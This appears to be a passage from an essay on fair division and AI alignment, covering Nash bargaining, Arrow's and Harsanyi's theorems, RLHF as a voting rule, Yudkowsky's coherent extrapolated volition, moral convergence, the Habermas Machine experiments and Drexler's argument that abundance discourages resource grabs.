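Nash derived this formula from four conditions: the outcome should be Pareto-efficient, parties in identical positions should get the same, the units used to measure someone's utility shouldn't matter, and removing options the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway shouldn't change the result. He proved that only the product rule meets all four. The proof assumes that at least one possible agreement is better for both parties than the fallback, and that the parties can use lotteries to mix agreements.

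Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of land, each values every unit equally, and both would get nothing without a deal. If A gets *x* units, the product of their gains is *x*(100 − *x*), which is largest at 50, so they split the land equally. Now suppose A could keep 40 units without a deal and B would still get nothing. The product becomes (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*), which is largest at 70, so A gets 70 units and B gets 30. Each gets what they would have had without a deal, plus half of the remaining 60 units.

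Nash's solution therefore reproduces any inequality in the fallbacks. In the earlier case, Ben could seize 90 units by force and leave Ana 5, with the other 5 ruined in the fighting. Nash's solution splits the 5 units saved by agreement equally, giving Ben 92.5 and Ana 7.5. Both gain, but Ben's share comes almost entirely from his ability to take the land, which is what Rawls objected to in bargains that reflect threat advantage. Anyone who wants a fairer result has to argue for different fallbacks. The product rule of Segal-Halevi and Sziklai amounts to Nash's solution with everyone's fallback set to nothing.

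The shape of people's values matters too. Suppose one party has linear values, the other has the bounded function used earlier, and neither gets anything without a deal. Nash's solution gives the satiable party about 9 of the 100 units and the linear party about 91, which is close to the 10–90 split that nearly satisfied both earlier.

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative that gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Suppose both have fallbacks of 0, Ana can use all 100 units, and Ben can use only 50. Nash's solution still gives them 50 each, which is all Ben can use and half of what Ana can. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ana about 67 units and Ben about 33, two thirds of what each can use. In the coast and forest example, it moves an eleventh of the coast from A to B, so both get about 73 points instead of 80 and 70. Like Nash's solution,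 it depends on the fallbacks. With linear values and fallbacks of 40 and 0, both solutions give 70 and 30.

All these calculations assume that we know what people want, but people may have reason to lie. Suppose B claims to value the coast at 60 and the forest at 40. If both people get nothing without an agreement, Nash's solution then gives B the whole forest and a sixth of the coast. Measured by their true values, B's share rises from 70 points to 75, and A's falls from 80 to about 67. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which nobody can gain by lying. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. B would then have no reason to lie, but he and A would each have a 50% chance of getting nothing.

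### What Arrow's theorem proves

Some writers on alignment argue that combining people's values is impossible in principle. Yampolskiy cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting to support his view that merging people's values probably means sacrificing somebody's interests. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to systems trained on human judgments and concludes that any voting rule that meets Arrow's conditions must give one person all decision-making authority.

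Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of the options into a single social ranking. He required a rule to produce a complete and consistent ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking must place the preferred option higher. The social ranking of any two options may depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rules meeting all these requirements are dictatorships, in which the social ranking follows one person's strict preferences whatever anyone else wants.

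Majority voting has the kind of problem that Arrow generalised. Suppose Ana, Ben and a third farmer, Eva, each want as much land as possible and vote on three ways to divide 90 units.

| Division | Ana | Ben | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Y | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Z | 65 | 0 | 25 |

Ana and Ben prefer Y to X, Ana and Eva prefer Z to Y, and Ben and Eva prefer X to Z. Whichever division they pick, a majority would rather have another. The eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet discovered such cycles, and Yampolskiy cites work on them.

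But suppose that without an agreement the three would quarrel and end up with 20 units each. Then X is the only one of these divisions acceptable to all three, since Y leaves Eva with nothing and Z leaves Ben with nothing. The cycle still exists, but it doesn't affect whether everyone can do better than their fallback.

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out acceptable allocations, because it concerns a much more demanding task. Finding an acceptable allocation means finding one outcome for the people who actually exist and comparing it only with the fallback. Arrow wanted a method that would rank every pair of options for any group of people, whatever their preferences. A rule that ranks one option above another only when everyone prefers it avoids dictatorship, respects unanimity, never contradicts itself and ignores irrelevant alternatives. It fails Arrow's test only because it leaves many pairs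 unranked, such as 50/50 and 70/30 divisions between two people who both want more.

Choosing among several acceptable allocations requires more than unanimity. Nash's solution ranks all of them, but it measures each gain relative to the fallback outcome, so its ranking of two allocations depends on a third outcome, which Arrow's independence condition forbids. Many people would rather give up that condition than the hope of a fair bargain, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) mentions a huge literature on the effects of weakening Arrow's requirements.

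The theorem is more of a problem for a system that must rank every possible outcome. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) argues that learning an objective from human feedback does not avoid the problem if the result is still a complete ordering. The system must then violate some of the principles behind the impossibility theorems or explicitly represent uncertainty about which outcome is better. This is a reason for care in building such an objective, but it does not show that somebody must end up below their fallback.

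Yampolskiy's conclusion is right on a stricter reading, in which "sacrificing" someone's interests means giving them less than their favourite outcome. Merging values often requires this, but Arrow's theorem isn't needed to show it. If two farmers want a total of 110 units and only 100 exist, at least one of them must get less than they want.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi obtained a complete ranking in 1955 by using more information than Arrow allowed. He assumed that each person's preferences over risky options satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the social ranking satisfies them too. He added that if everyone is indifferent between two options, the social ranking must be indifferent as well. It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

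*W* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*u*<sub>n</sub>

If we adopt the stronger condition that an option must rank higher whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights are all positive. Harsanyi's theorem places no other restriction on them. Even equal weights involve a judgment about how to compare two people, because A's 100 points and B's 100 points may not represent the same amount of welfare.

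In the coast and forest example, equal weights give A the coast and B the forest. If B's points count three times as much as A's, B gets the coast too and A gets nothing, because three times 30 is more than 80. The weights matter even more when both people want the same thing. If Ana and Ben have linear values for the same uniform land and Ana's weight is one per cent higher than Ben's, maximizing the weighted sum gives her all of it.

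A system that maximised such a sum could therefore push someone below their fallback while satisfying all of Harsanyi's conditions. His theorem is still compatible with acceptable divisions. Sagara (2006), in *An existence result on partitioning of a measurable space*, shows that, under certain conditions, every efficient division maximises some weighted sum. In those cases, people could first agree on an efficient division that they all accept, then find weights for which it maximises the sum. But the weights would then come from the bargain, so Harsanyi's theorem would not determine who gets what.

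### Combining preferences in trained models

Developers of language models already use a rule for combining people's preferences, often without having chosen it as one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the standard method ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that favours options with broad support over ones that divide people. With a less flexible reward model, it can rank one answer above another when everyone prefers the second. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how far average utility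 can fall below the best achievable average. The worst case depends on β, a number that is higher when people's choices reflect their preferences more reliably. For large β, the best achievable average can be at least about β times what RLHF delivers, and far more if training also has to keep the model close to its original behaviour. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, named after Nash's work on games, not his bargaining solution, limits the ratio to about half of β. No method can guarantee better if each person makes only one comparison. These worst-case results concern average utility, so even a model with no such loss could serve some people badly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't reflect society's preferences, and that some of the proposed links between voting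 theory and training are not yet settled practice.

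## Whether reflection would bring people's values into agreement

So far Clara, who wants no animal to suffer, and David, who wants wild nature to continue, have had fixed views. But people are often wrong about the facts their wishes depend on, or haven't thought those wishes through. David may never have considered how many young animals starve, and Clara may overestimate how much an insect can feel. If learning more brought them closer together, they would have less conflict to settle, however much land there was.

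*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) bases a proposal for superintelligence on the possibility that reflection would bring people's values into agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts with a man named Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is actually in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

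A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were closer to the person they wish to be. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence estimate this for everyone alive, including how people would influence each other as they learned, and act on the wishes that fit together. The proposal is usually called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

In a harder case, Fred wants to kill a man named Steve. Fred says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he had less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Dworkin's proposal to disregard external preferences would also exclude Fred's wish, but because it concerns somebody else's life.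 CEV excludes it because Fred himself would reject it, so CEV would not exclude the wish if Fred still endorsed his hatred after reflection.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect more agreement after extrapolation. Some disagreements rest on factual mistakes or bad reasoning, and others on impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks that different people's goodwill can be combined in a way that their hatred can't. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wanted good things for everyone. But two people who love all humanity can still disagree about some things, such as what to build on the Temple Mount.

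### How CEV weighs people's wishes

Yudkowsky used three measures of how far a system can rely on an extrapolated wish, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them. One, *spread*, is how unpredictable the wish is. If the best prediction is that Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his wish about bananas is spread out. Another, *muddle*, is how far the wish contradicts itself, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.

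*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

A wish has *coherence* when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree on it, with little muddle or spread and no strong disagreement. Coherence differs from a majority vote because strong feelings and settled convictions count for more than weak or confused ones. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

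He gives no formula for this. If the wishes of the 60 per cent count for one point per person, those of the 10 per cent must count for at least six points per person to balance them. Somebody has to decide how to compare the strength of different people's wishes, a problem that Harsanyi's weighted sum also leaves open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the proposal, gives the example of vegans, who would not need to control the system to protect animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that cared a great deal could prevail.

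Yudkowsky also requires less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. This difference makes sense if the predictions may be wrong. If a valley has a hundred possible uses, wrongly forbidding one still leaves ninety-nine, but wrongly requiring one rules out all the rest.

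### What happens when wishes still conflict

CEV does not force people's volitions to agree, and Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent. He would allow the system to try a few plausible definitions of "want", for example by extrapolating further, but not to keep searching until it found one that gave the desired answer. Where the future depends on choices people haven't made yet, the system should leave their options open. If the predictions are too chaotic, it should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down, so that it fails "visibly and safely". In a remark quoted on the LessWrong wiki, Yudkowsky also says that the system should act only on the coherent parts of what people want.

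According to Arbital, a system that found that people agree about not being killed but disagree about pizza toppings should protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings. This works because one person's choice of topping doesn't limit anyone else's. Arbital also considers a case of scarcity, in which two people want juice but only one kind can be brought. If there is no kind they both like, Arbital suggests finding one that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, and flipping a coin to decide who gets the juice they like. The loser still gets mediocre juice, but if two farmers tossed a coin for a reservoir, the loser would have no reservoir at all.

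Leaving land alone favours whoever prefers the state it was in when the system started. If David's forest already exists, leaving it alone gives David what he wants and the animals go on suffering, but if the planet is still barren, leaving it alone gives Clara what she wants. Waiting also wastes the sun's energy, which radiates away whether or not anyone collects it. If the system shuts down, everyone gets their fallback, which favours whoever was already powerful.

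Yudkowsky could reply that CEV is meant to be temporary. He guesses that people would want it to give civilisation emergency first aid, not decide their future for them. A pause of a few years while people think is a small loss if the alternative is an irreversible mistake. But someone still has to divide the resources afterwards, and the pause helps only if people come closer to agreement or find terms they can all accept.

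Part of the difficulty is that the essay discusses CEV both as a starting procedure and as a "Nice Place to Live", and Yudkowsky says in it that he had been "conflating the two purposes". The starting procedure is only meant to find out what system people would want, which could be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. He then decided that his rules about coherence and influence belonged mainly to the place to live. If they also governed the starting procedure, it might be too hard to get enough agreement to replace the programmers' first design. A view that won strongly enough might therefore need to be able to rewrite the procedure without compromising.

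CEV as a starting procedure therefore doesn't determine who gets the land, and the system that replaces it might not treat everyone acceptably. Yudkowsky admits that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, which could leave the minority worse off than if nobody had built the system. He considers having a "Last Judge" review the predicted result and either approve it or stop the process, but he would not let the programmers edit the result to suit themselves.

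Another possibility is to let people's extrapolated volitions bargain. Arbital mentions Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which a minority can spend much of its limited influence on the decisions it cares about most. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed with Thomas Cederborg that the original version has a dangerous fallback, in which each participant has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and everyone else rates hell at −100, the best future at +1 and an empty future at 0. If all the other possible dictators would create the best future, the fallback is worth

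0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to an ordinary person. The 1 per cent could then demand all the resources in exchange for not creating hell. Everyone else would be slightly better off accepting, even if they got nothing. Yudkowsky took this as more than enough reason not to use that fallback. The problem would disappear if nobody still wanted such things after reflection, so it matters how far people's values would actually converge.

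### A dilemma about moral convergence

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would make people's values converge very far. They ask whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. Their four-step argument depends on whether moral realism is true, meaning whether there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinions.

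1. Moral realism is either true or false.
2. If it is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as strange or even alien, so they might not act on it even if they learned it.
3. If it is false, people reflect from different starting points and by different methods, and no independent fact draws them to the same conclusion.
4. Either way, we should not expect most people to reach the same view and act on it.

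The second step allows for two accounts of moral belief. If believing that something is right automatically gives people some motivation to do it, they may avoid learning moral facts that conflict with their interests. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest this may be why people dislike lectures about giving to charity. If moral beliefs don't automatically motivate people, everyone could learn the moral facts and ignore them.

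This step is less of a problem for CEV than for ordinary moral persuasion, because the system would estimate what people would want if they knew more, whether or not they would choose to learn it. But Yudkowsky also says that the system should count only the parts of a personality that the person would want counted, which might let people exclude an unwelcome moral truth. And if people today could not understand the correct view, it would be a long distance from their current wishes, so it could more easily justify a warning than a positive plan.

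If human moral intuitions are a reasonable guide to the moral facts, the correct view might resemble what many people already believe rather than seem alien to them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think agreement is more likely if moral realism is true, but far from guaranteed.

The third step concerns the view that one outcome is better than another for a person if an idealised version of that person would prefer it. But there are many ways to idealise someone. People can differ about how to resolve contradictions in their values, how much to trust intuition over a simple theory, and how far they are willing to move from their current beliefs. Claiming that one of these methods is objectively correct would be hard to reconcile with the doubts about objective correctness that led people to reject realism.

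Even two hedonists, who both think only pleasure matters, may disagree about the best use of resources. They have to decide which experiences are most pleasant and which brains or computers produce them most efficiently. Some possible experiences may be unlike anything a human has felt. Forethought's essay compares the chance of agreement to that of two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

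But how much this matters depends on how good each person thinks the other's favourite is. Suppose the two hedonists have linear values and each uses 50 of 100 units to produce their favourite experience. If each thinks the other's favourite is 90 per cent as good as their own, each gets 95 per cent of what they could get by controlling everything. This falls to 60 per cent if each thinks the other's favourite is only 20 per cent as good, and to 50 per cent if each thinks it is worthless. The difficulty of agreeing exactly therefore does not show that near-full satisfaction is impossible.

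Moorhouse and MacAskill give two reasons why the moral agreement we see today may not last. First, people have done very little reflecting. Two people who start in the same place and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. Second, people often conform for practical reasons. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy in the nineteenth century, but the US government put it under intense pressure, and in 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

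Better advice might not be enough to bring people's values into agreement. With superintelligent help, each person could simulate millions of years of their own reflection, and many factual disagreements would probably disappear. But people might not do what their simulated selves recommended. For example, you might buy your partner a birthday present even if you expected that, after ages of moral thought, you would no longer see a reason to favour your partner over a stranger.

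Moorhouse and MacAskill think humans are less likely to converge only with one another, as people often suppose, than to show almost no convergence or to converge with aliens and AI systems too. Shared human preferences seem too vague to lead everyone to the same precise view, whereas a strong enough moral argument might persuade any thinking being. This counts against CEV's reliance on shared human psychology, but Moorhouse and MacAskill also set a very demanding standard, which is whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future. People who fall short of that could still agree to prevent a disaster, or trade with one another where they disagree.

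### Small differences taken to extremes

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith raises a similar doubt using Yudkowsky's own arguments about AI. Yudkowsky warns that a very powerful system with slightly wrong values could create an almost worthless future. Two sets of values may agree about familiar cases, but a powerful system searches far beyond them, and the outcome that scores highest on one set may score very badly on the other. Carlsmith asks why the same would not apply to differences between humans.

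He gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. They have similar brains and ways of thinking, and often read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Yudkowsky thinks that a future in which people repeat one perfect experience forever would have lost nearly all its value, while some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with it.

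People with conflicting values might come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Human minds are messy and partly inconsistent, and different people could resolve their inconsistencies in different ways. He says people might deliberately avoid conclusions that depended on accidents of how they reflected, but that this too would need evidence.

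The forum post *CEV* argues that extrapolating people's values could make agreement harder. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a utilitarian and a libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, yet each one's ideal universe might be hell for the others. What they would do with complete power depends much more on their ideologies than on their everyday manners. The post suggests finding what people have in common before extrapolating. This would start from more agreement, but it could preserve errors that people share today.

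One reply to the post was that extrapolation would make people think about their ideals less abstractly. Someone who really anticipated living in their imagined paradise might notice that they would hate it. This seems plausible for some ideals, but Clara and David could both picture a wild forest in detail and still disagree about whether it should exist.

Even complete agreement on a moral theory may not end a conflict. If Bob and Sally are both egoists, Bob wants what is best for Bob and Sally wants what is best for Sally. They can agree about every fact, and about what makes a life go well, and still want the same piece of land. To settle the conflict, they need to care about each other's interests or agree on a rule for dividing the land.

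The argument that most people would create a worthless future if they had total power rests on assumptions that Carlsmith considers open to question. He thinks many people would do far better than that, and that much of the danger comes from imagining that anyone has total power. People already live together without identical values, partly because laws and other checks limit what each of them can do.

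### What the Habermas Machine achieved

Researchers have tested whether AI can help people agree over about an hour, though nobody can test millions of years of reflection. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

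1. Members of a small group, usually five people, privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule selects the best candidates.
3. The members rank these candidates and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account. The members rank these too, then choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

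To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, each with one member as mediator. The mediators had training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, averaging about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

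Revising the statements also helped. In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. To test whether they preferred it just because it came later and they had put more work into it, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 50 groups, in which everyone wrote criticisms but the system used them for only some of the statements. Participants ranked those statements higher than the others.

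The researchers also measured division within groups by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. If 80 per cent agree with a proposal and 20 per cent disagree, the score is 60, and an evenly split group scores zero. Groups became less divided after using the machine, but not after simply reading each other's opinions. Support for majority positions increased, so some of the change may have come from minorities moving towards the majority. The main results held in a virtual citizens' assembly that was demographically representative of the UK.

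A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, says that the simulated vote contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. The first statements represented majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their support, but the revised ones gave minority views more weight than that. It also warns that the system might predict preferences less accurately for people who don't write in standard English.

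*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which one person in each online political conversation had an AI assistant that suggested ways to word their messages. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let their opponents express their views, but neither side's policy positions changed. Such help may still be useful for dividing resources, since people can accept terms without agreeing about what is good.

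### From a shared statement to an allocation

People in the Habermas Machine experiments could all endorse the same statement without giving anything up. Ana and Ben could agree that "every farmer should have enough land" while still disagreeing about who gets the ten units they both want. The 56 per cent result also shows only that people tended to prefer one statement to another, not that 56 per cent of groups reached full agreement or that anyone would have accepted a smaller share of something as a result.

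The conditions were also easier than in many real conflicts. The researchers chose questions to minimise offensive comments, and participants were discussing public policy, not bargaining over their own property. With more at stake, they would have had more reason to exaggerate their demands. An hour of discussion among people in one country is also weak evidence about whether Clara and David would agree or drift further apart after a million years.

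People sometimes agree on a rule for dividing something scarce. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes a dispute over kidney transplants in the United States in the early 2000s. The existing rules were based on how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life they could expect. Critics asked whether this was fair to older people and whether it gave enough weight to urgent need. Many rounds of public consultation produced a ten-variable formula that doctors and patient groups widely praised, but the process took 20 years.

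Agreement on the formula did not produce more kidneys, so some patients still had to wait. That agreement was also easier to reach because almost everyone involved wanted the kidneys to save or improve lives. Clara and David would first have to agree whether to create wild forests at all.

Arbital expresses the hope that people who disagree about values could agree on a procedure, much as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron both trust experiments to settle the question. The comparison works best if there is a correct answer to find, which is less clear for values. Arbital also notes that agreeing on a procedure is easier before anyone knows the result. Ana and Ben might both accept a rule because each expects to do well under it, but one might object when the system announces the shares.

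## Whether far greater resources would end the conflict

Ana and Ben would have less reason to object to their shares if even the smaller one made its owner rich. Drexler develops this idea in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. A thousandfold increase in resources served earlier as a test of which conflicts come from scarcity. Drexler treats such an increase as something AI may bring about, and he thinks the prospect alone could persuade rivals to cooperate before it happens. He calls an outcome "Paretotopian" if a wide range of people today would strongly prefer it to the present, because almost everyone would be better off and almost nobody worse off.

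### Drexler's argument

The argument runs as follows.

1. AI could multiply the resources available to everyone, perhaps by a thousand, soon enough for today's decision-makers to plan around it.
2. An extra unit of resources matters less to someone who already has a lot.
3. After such a large expansion, getting nine tenths of everything instead of half therefore adds little, compared with what either share adds to the present.
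4. Trying to take nine tenths provokes resistance, and a war could cost both sides the expansion.
5. Each side therefore does best to aim for a division that the other would regard as reasonably fair.

In a 2018 talk, Drexler supported the first premise by describing research and development as a collection of tasks. AI can automate more and more of these tasks, including developing better AI, so technology improves faster and faster. At 3.5 per cent a year, which he gives as the usual rate of global growth, an economy takes about 12 years to grow by half and 200 years to grow a thousandfold. So until now, nobody negotiating over land or oil has had to consider a thousandfold jump.

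Physics would allow a thousandfold increase in the power that humanity controls. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that power at about 12 trillion watts, and a thousand times as much would be roughly 6 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This doesn't show that AI will deliver such an increase, or when. Drexler asks what rivals should do if they come to expect it.

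He imagines two rivals, A and B, who each hold half a unit. The table shows what B would have after an expansion, depending on how A behaves.

| | B's holding after a 1.5-fold expansion | B's holding after a 1,000-fold expansion |
|---|---|---|
| A and B share equally | 0.75 | 500 |
| A takes all the gains | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A takes 90 per cent of the total | 0.15 | 100 |

B still has much to fear after the smaller expansion. If A takes 90 per cent of the total, B has less than a third of what it has now. If A takes the same share after the thousandfold expansion, B has 200 times as much as today. In the talk, Drexler imagined billionaires who remain the richest and build starships, while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft.

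He gives two other reasons to expect less conflict. Some wants can be fully met, so people stop competing once they have enough. Information is becoming more important, and one person's use of a song or a medical discovery leaves just as much of it for everyone else.

### What a larger share is worth

Drexler illustrates the second premise with logarithmic utility, on which every doubling of resources is worth the same. But this function doesn't make the larger share any less attractive. If the total is *Q*, taking 90 per cent instead of 50 per cent adds

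ln(0.9*Q*) − ln(0.5*Q*) = ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59

The total cancels out, so the extra 40 per cent is worth 0.59 whether A and B are dividing one unit or a thousand.

The gain from sharing equally does change, from ln 1.5, or about 0.41, after the smaller expansion to ln 1,000, or about 6.91, after the larger one. So taking 90 per cent instead would add about 145 per cent to A's gain in the first case and less than 9 per cent in the second. The third premise is true on this relative reading, but a prize can be small relative to what someone already expects and still be worth taking if they lose nothing by taking it.

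In a footnote, Drexler considers someone who receives $100,000 a year and might receive $200,000 instead. He then supposes that the same person is about to receive either $100 million or $200 million. Logarithmic utility gives the two doublings equal value, but Drexler thinks most people would care much more about the first. He concludes that the value people see in an outcome depends on their current situation, so someone who lives on $100,000 today sees $100 million and $200 million as about equally miraculous.

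This seems to describe accurately how people feel before a windfall. It amounts to replacing the logarithm, at least at the moment of decision, with something closer to the bounded function *r*/(*r* + 1). If one unit is $100,000, the first doubling is worth about 0.17 under that function and the second about 0.0005.

But people's point of view changes when they become rich. After some years on $100 million, the person may want the second $100 million quite badly. Drexler accepts part of this. He says that his argument needs what is in effect one decision about the whole expansion, and that a series of smaller decisions would be different. A and B would have to agree on the division while both still see it from the present, and neither could be free to reopen it later.

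### When trying to take more pays

Greater resources also raise the cost of a failed grab. Suppose that the total is about to grow by a factor *k*. Sharing equally gives A 0.5*k*. A successful attempt to take 90 per cent gives A 0.9*k*, but a failed one leads to a conflict that destroys the expansion and returns A to 0.5. If *p* is the chance of failure and A has logarithmic utility, the attempt is better than sharing when

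(1 − *p*) ln(0.9*k*) + *p* ln(0.5) > ln(0.5*k*)

which simplifies to

*p* < ln 1.8 / ln(1.8*k*)

The table gives the highest chance of failure at which the attempt still pays, for this function and for the linear and bounded ones.

| Expansion | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 71% | 59% | 61% |
| 10-fold | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| 1,000-fold | 44% | 8% | 0.1% |

With logarithmic utility and a 1.5-fold expansion, A should try to take 90 per cent even if the attempt will probably fail. After a thousandfold expansion, A should try only if it is at least 92 per cent sure of success. This supports most of Drexler's conclusion without assuming that the larger share is worth less. Drexler himself says in his talk that the expected gain from trying to take everything is negative once we allow for the danger of conflict.

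With linear values, by contrast, the threshold falls from 71 per cent and levels off at about 44 per cent (four ninths) as resources expand. Someone with linear values and a 60 per cent chance of winning should then try to take 90 per cent of the resources, however rich both sides would be if they shared.

These figures also depend on what happens when a grab fails. If the expansion happens whatever A and B do, and the loser of the struggle still gets 10 per cent of it, the threshold with logarithmic utility is ln 1.8 / ln 9, or about 27 per cent, for an expansion of any size. Abundance discourages a grab only to the extent that the grab puts the abundance at risk. A war that wrecks the world's factories would put it at risk, but a lawsuit over who owns an asteroid probably wouldn't.

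The speed of the expansion matters too. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If A and B have shared equally so far and face a new decision at each doubling, and a side whose grab fails loses only the latest doubling, the threshold is 46 per cent every time. So a decade in which resources double each year could be more dangerous than one sudden jump that both sides see coming, even though the final wealth is the same either way.

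Finally, A acts on its own estimate of the chance of failure. An overconfident leader who estimates that chance at 5 per cent would go ahead in the thousandfold case even if the true figure were 50 per cent. Abundance raises the confidence a grab requires, but it doesn't make anyone's estimates more accurate.

### Evidence that returns diminish

The evidence on income and happiness fits the logarithm reasonably well. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported in 2010, using a large survey of Americans, that people's overall rating of their lives kept rising with the logarithm of income, but that their day-to-day emotional wellbeing stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had collected reports of people's feelings through a phone app, found no such plateau. He, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers re-examined the data and concluded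 in 2023 that happiness keeps rising with income for most people and levels off only among the unhappiest fifth.

If each doubling of income adds about the same amount to well-being, most people are not satiated at any income the surveys cover. Those incomes are far below the ones Drexler has in mind, since a thousandfold increase would take a household from $50,000 a year to $50 million. The surveys also compare richer and poorer people at a single time, so part of the benefit they measure may come from being richer than others. They measure how people feel about their own lives, but people want resources for other reasons too.

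Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers the optimistic argument that most people have both selfish and altruistic wants, and that the selfish ones usually level off sooner. If so, even someone with only a weak wish to do good would spend a growing share of their money on it as they got richer, and eventually almost all of it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this prediction with the behaviour of billionaires, who together own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5 per cent, billionaires could spend $800 billion a year without touching their capital. They give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6 per cent of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as weak evidence that much greater wealth would not make people much more generous.

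The evidence is weak partly because billionaires don't necessarily consume the money they keep. Some plan to leave it to charity when they die, and others want to keep control of a company. But the figure is some evidence against the idea that people with billions run out of uses for their wealth and stop caring who holds it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that selfish wants can be linear. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as good as 1,000, want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps, or want ever more shrines to himself. If rich people spend each extra dollar on the want with the slowest-diminishing returns, greater wealth gives such wants more influence, whether or not they are altruistic.

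An example shows how large this effect might be. Suppose Ana and Ben each get ln *c* points of value from consuming *c* units of resources. Ana also wants libraries, and Ben wants concert halls. Each building takes one unit and is worth a thousandth of a point to the person who wants it. Someone consuming *c* units gains about 1/*c* points from one more, so neither builds anything until they are consuming 1,000 units.

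While they share 100 units, they consume all of it and look like ordinary people with diminishing returns. If the total grows to 100,000 and they split it equally, each consumes 1,000 units and spends the other 49,000, or 98 per cent, on buildings. A grab is then worthwhile at any chance of failure up to about 43 per cent, which is close to the linear figure. Nobody could have learned this by watching them when they were poor, because their behaviour then would have suggested a limit of only 8 per cent.

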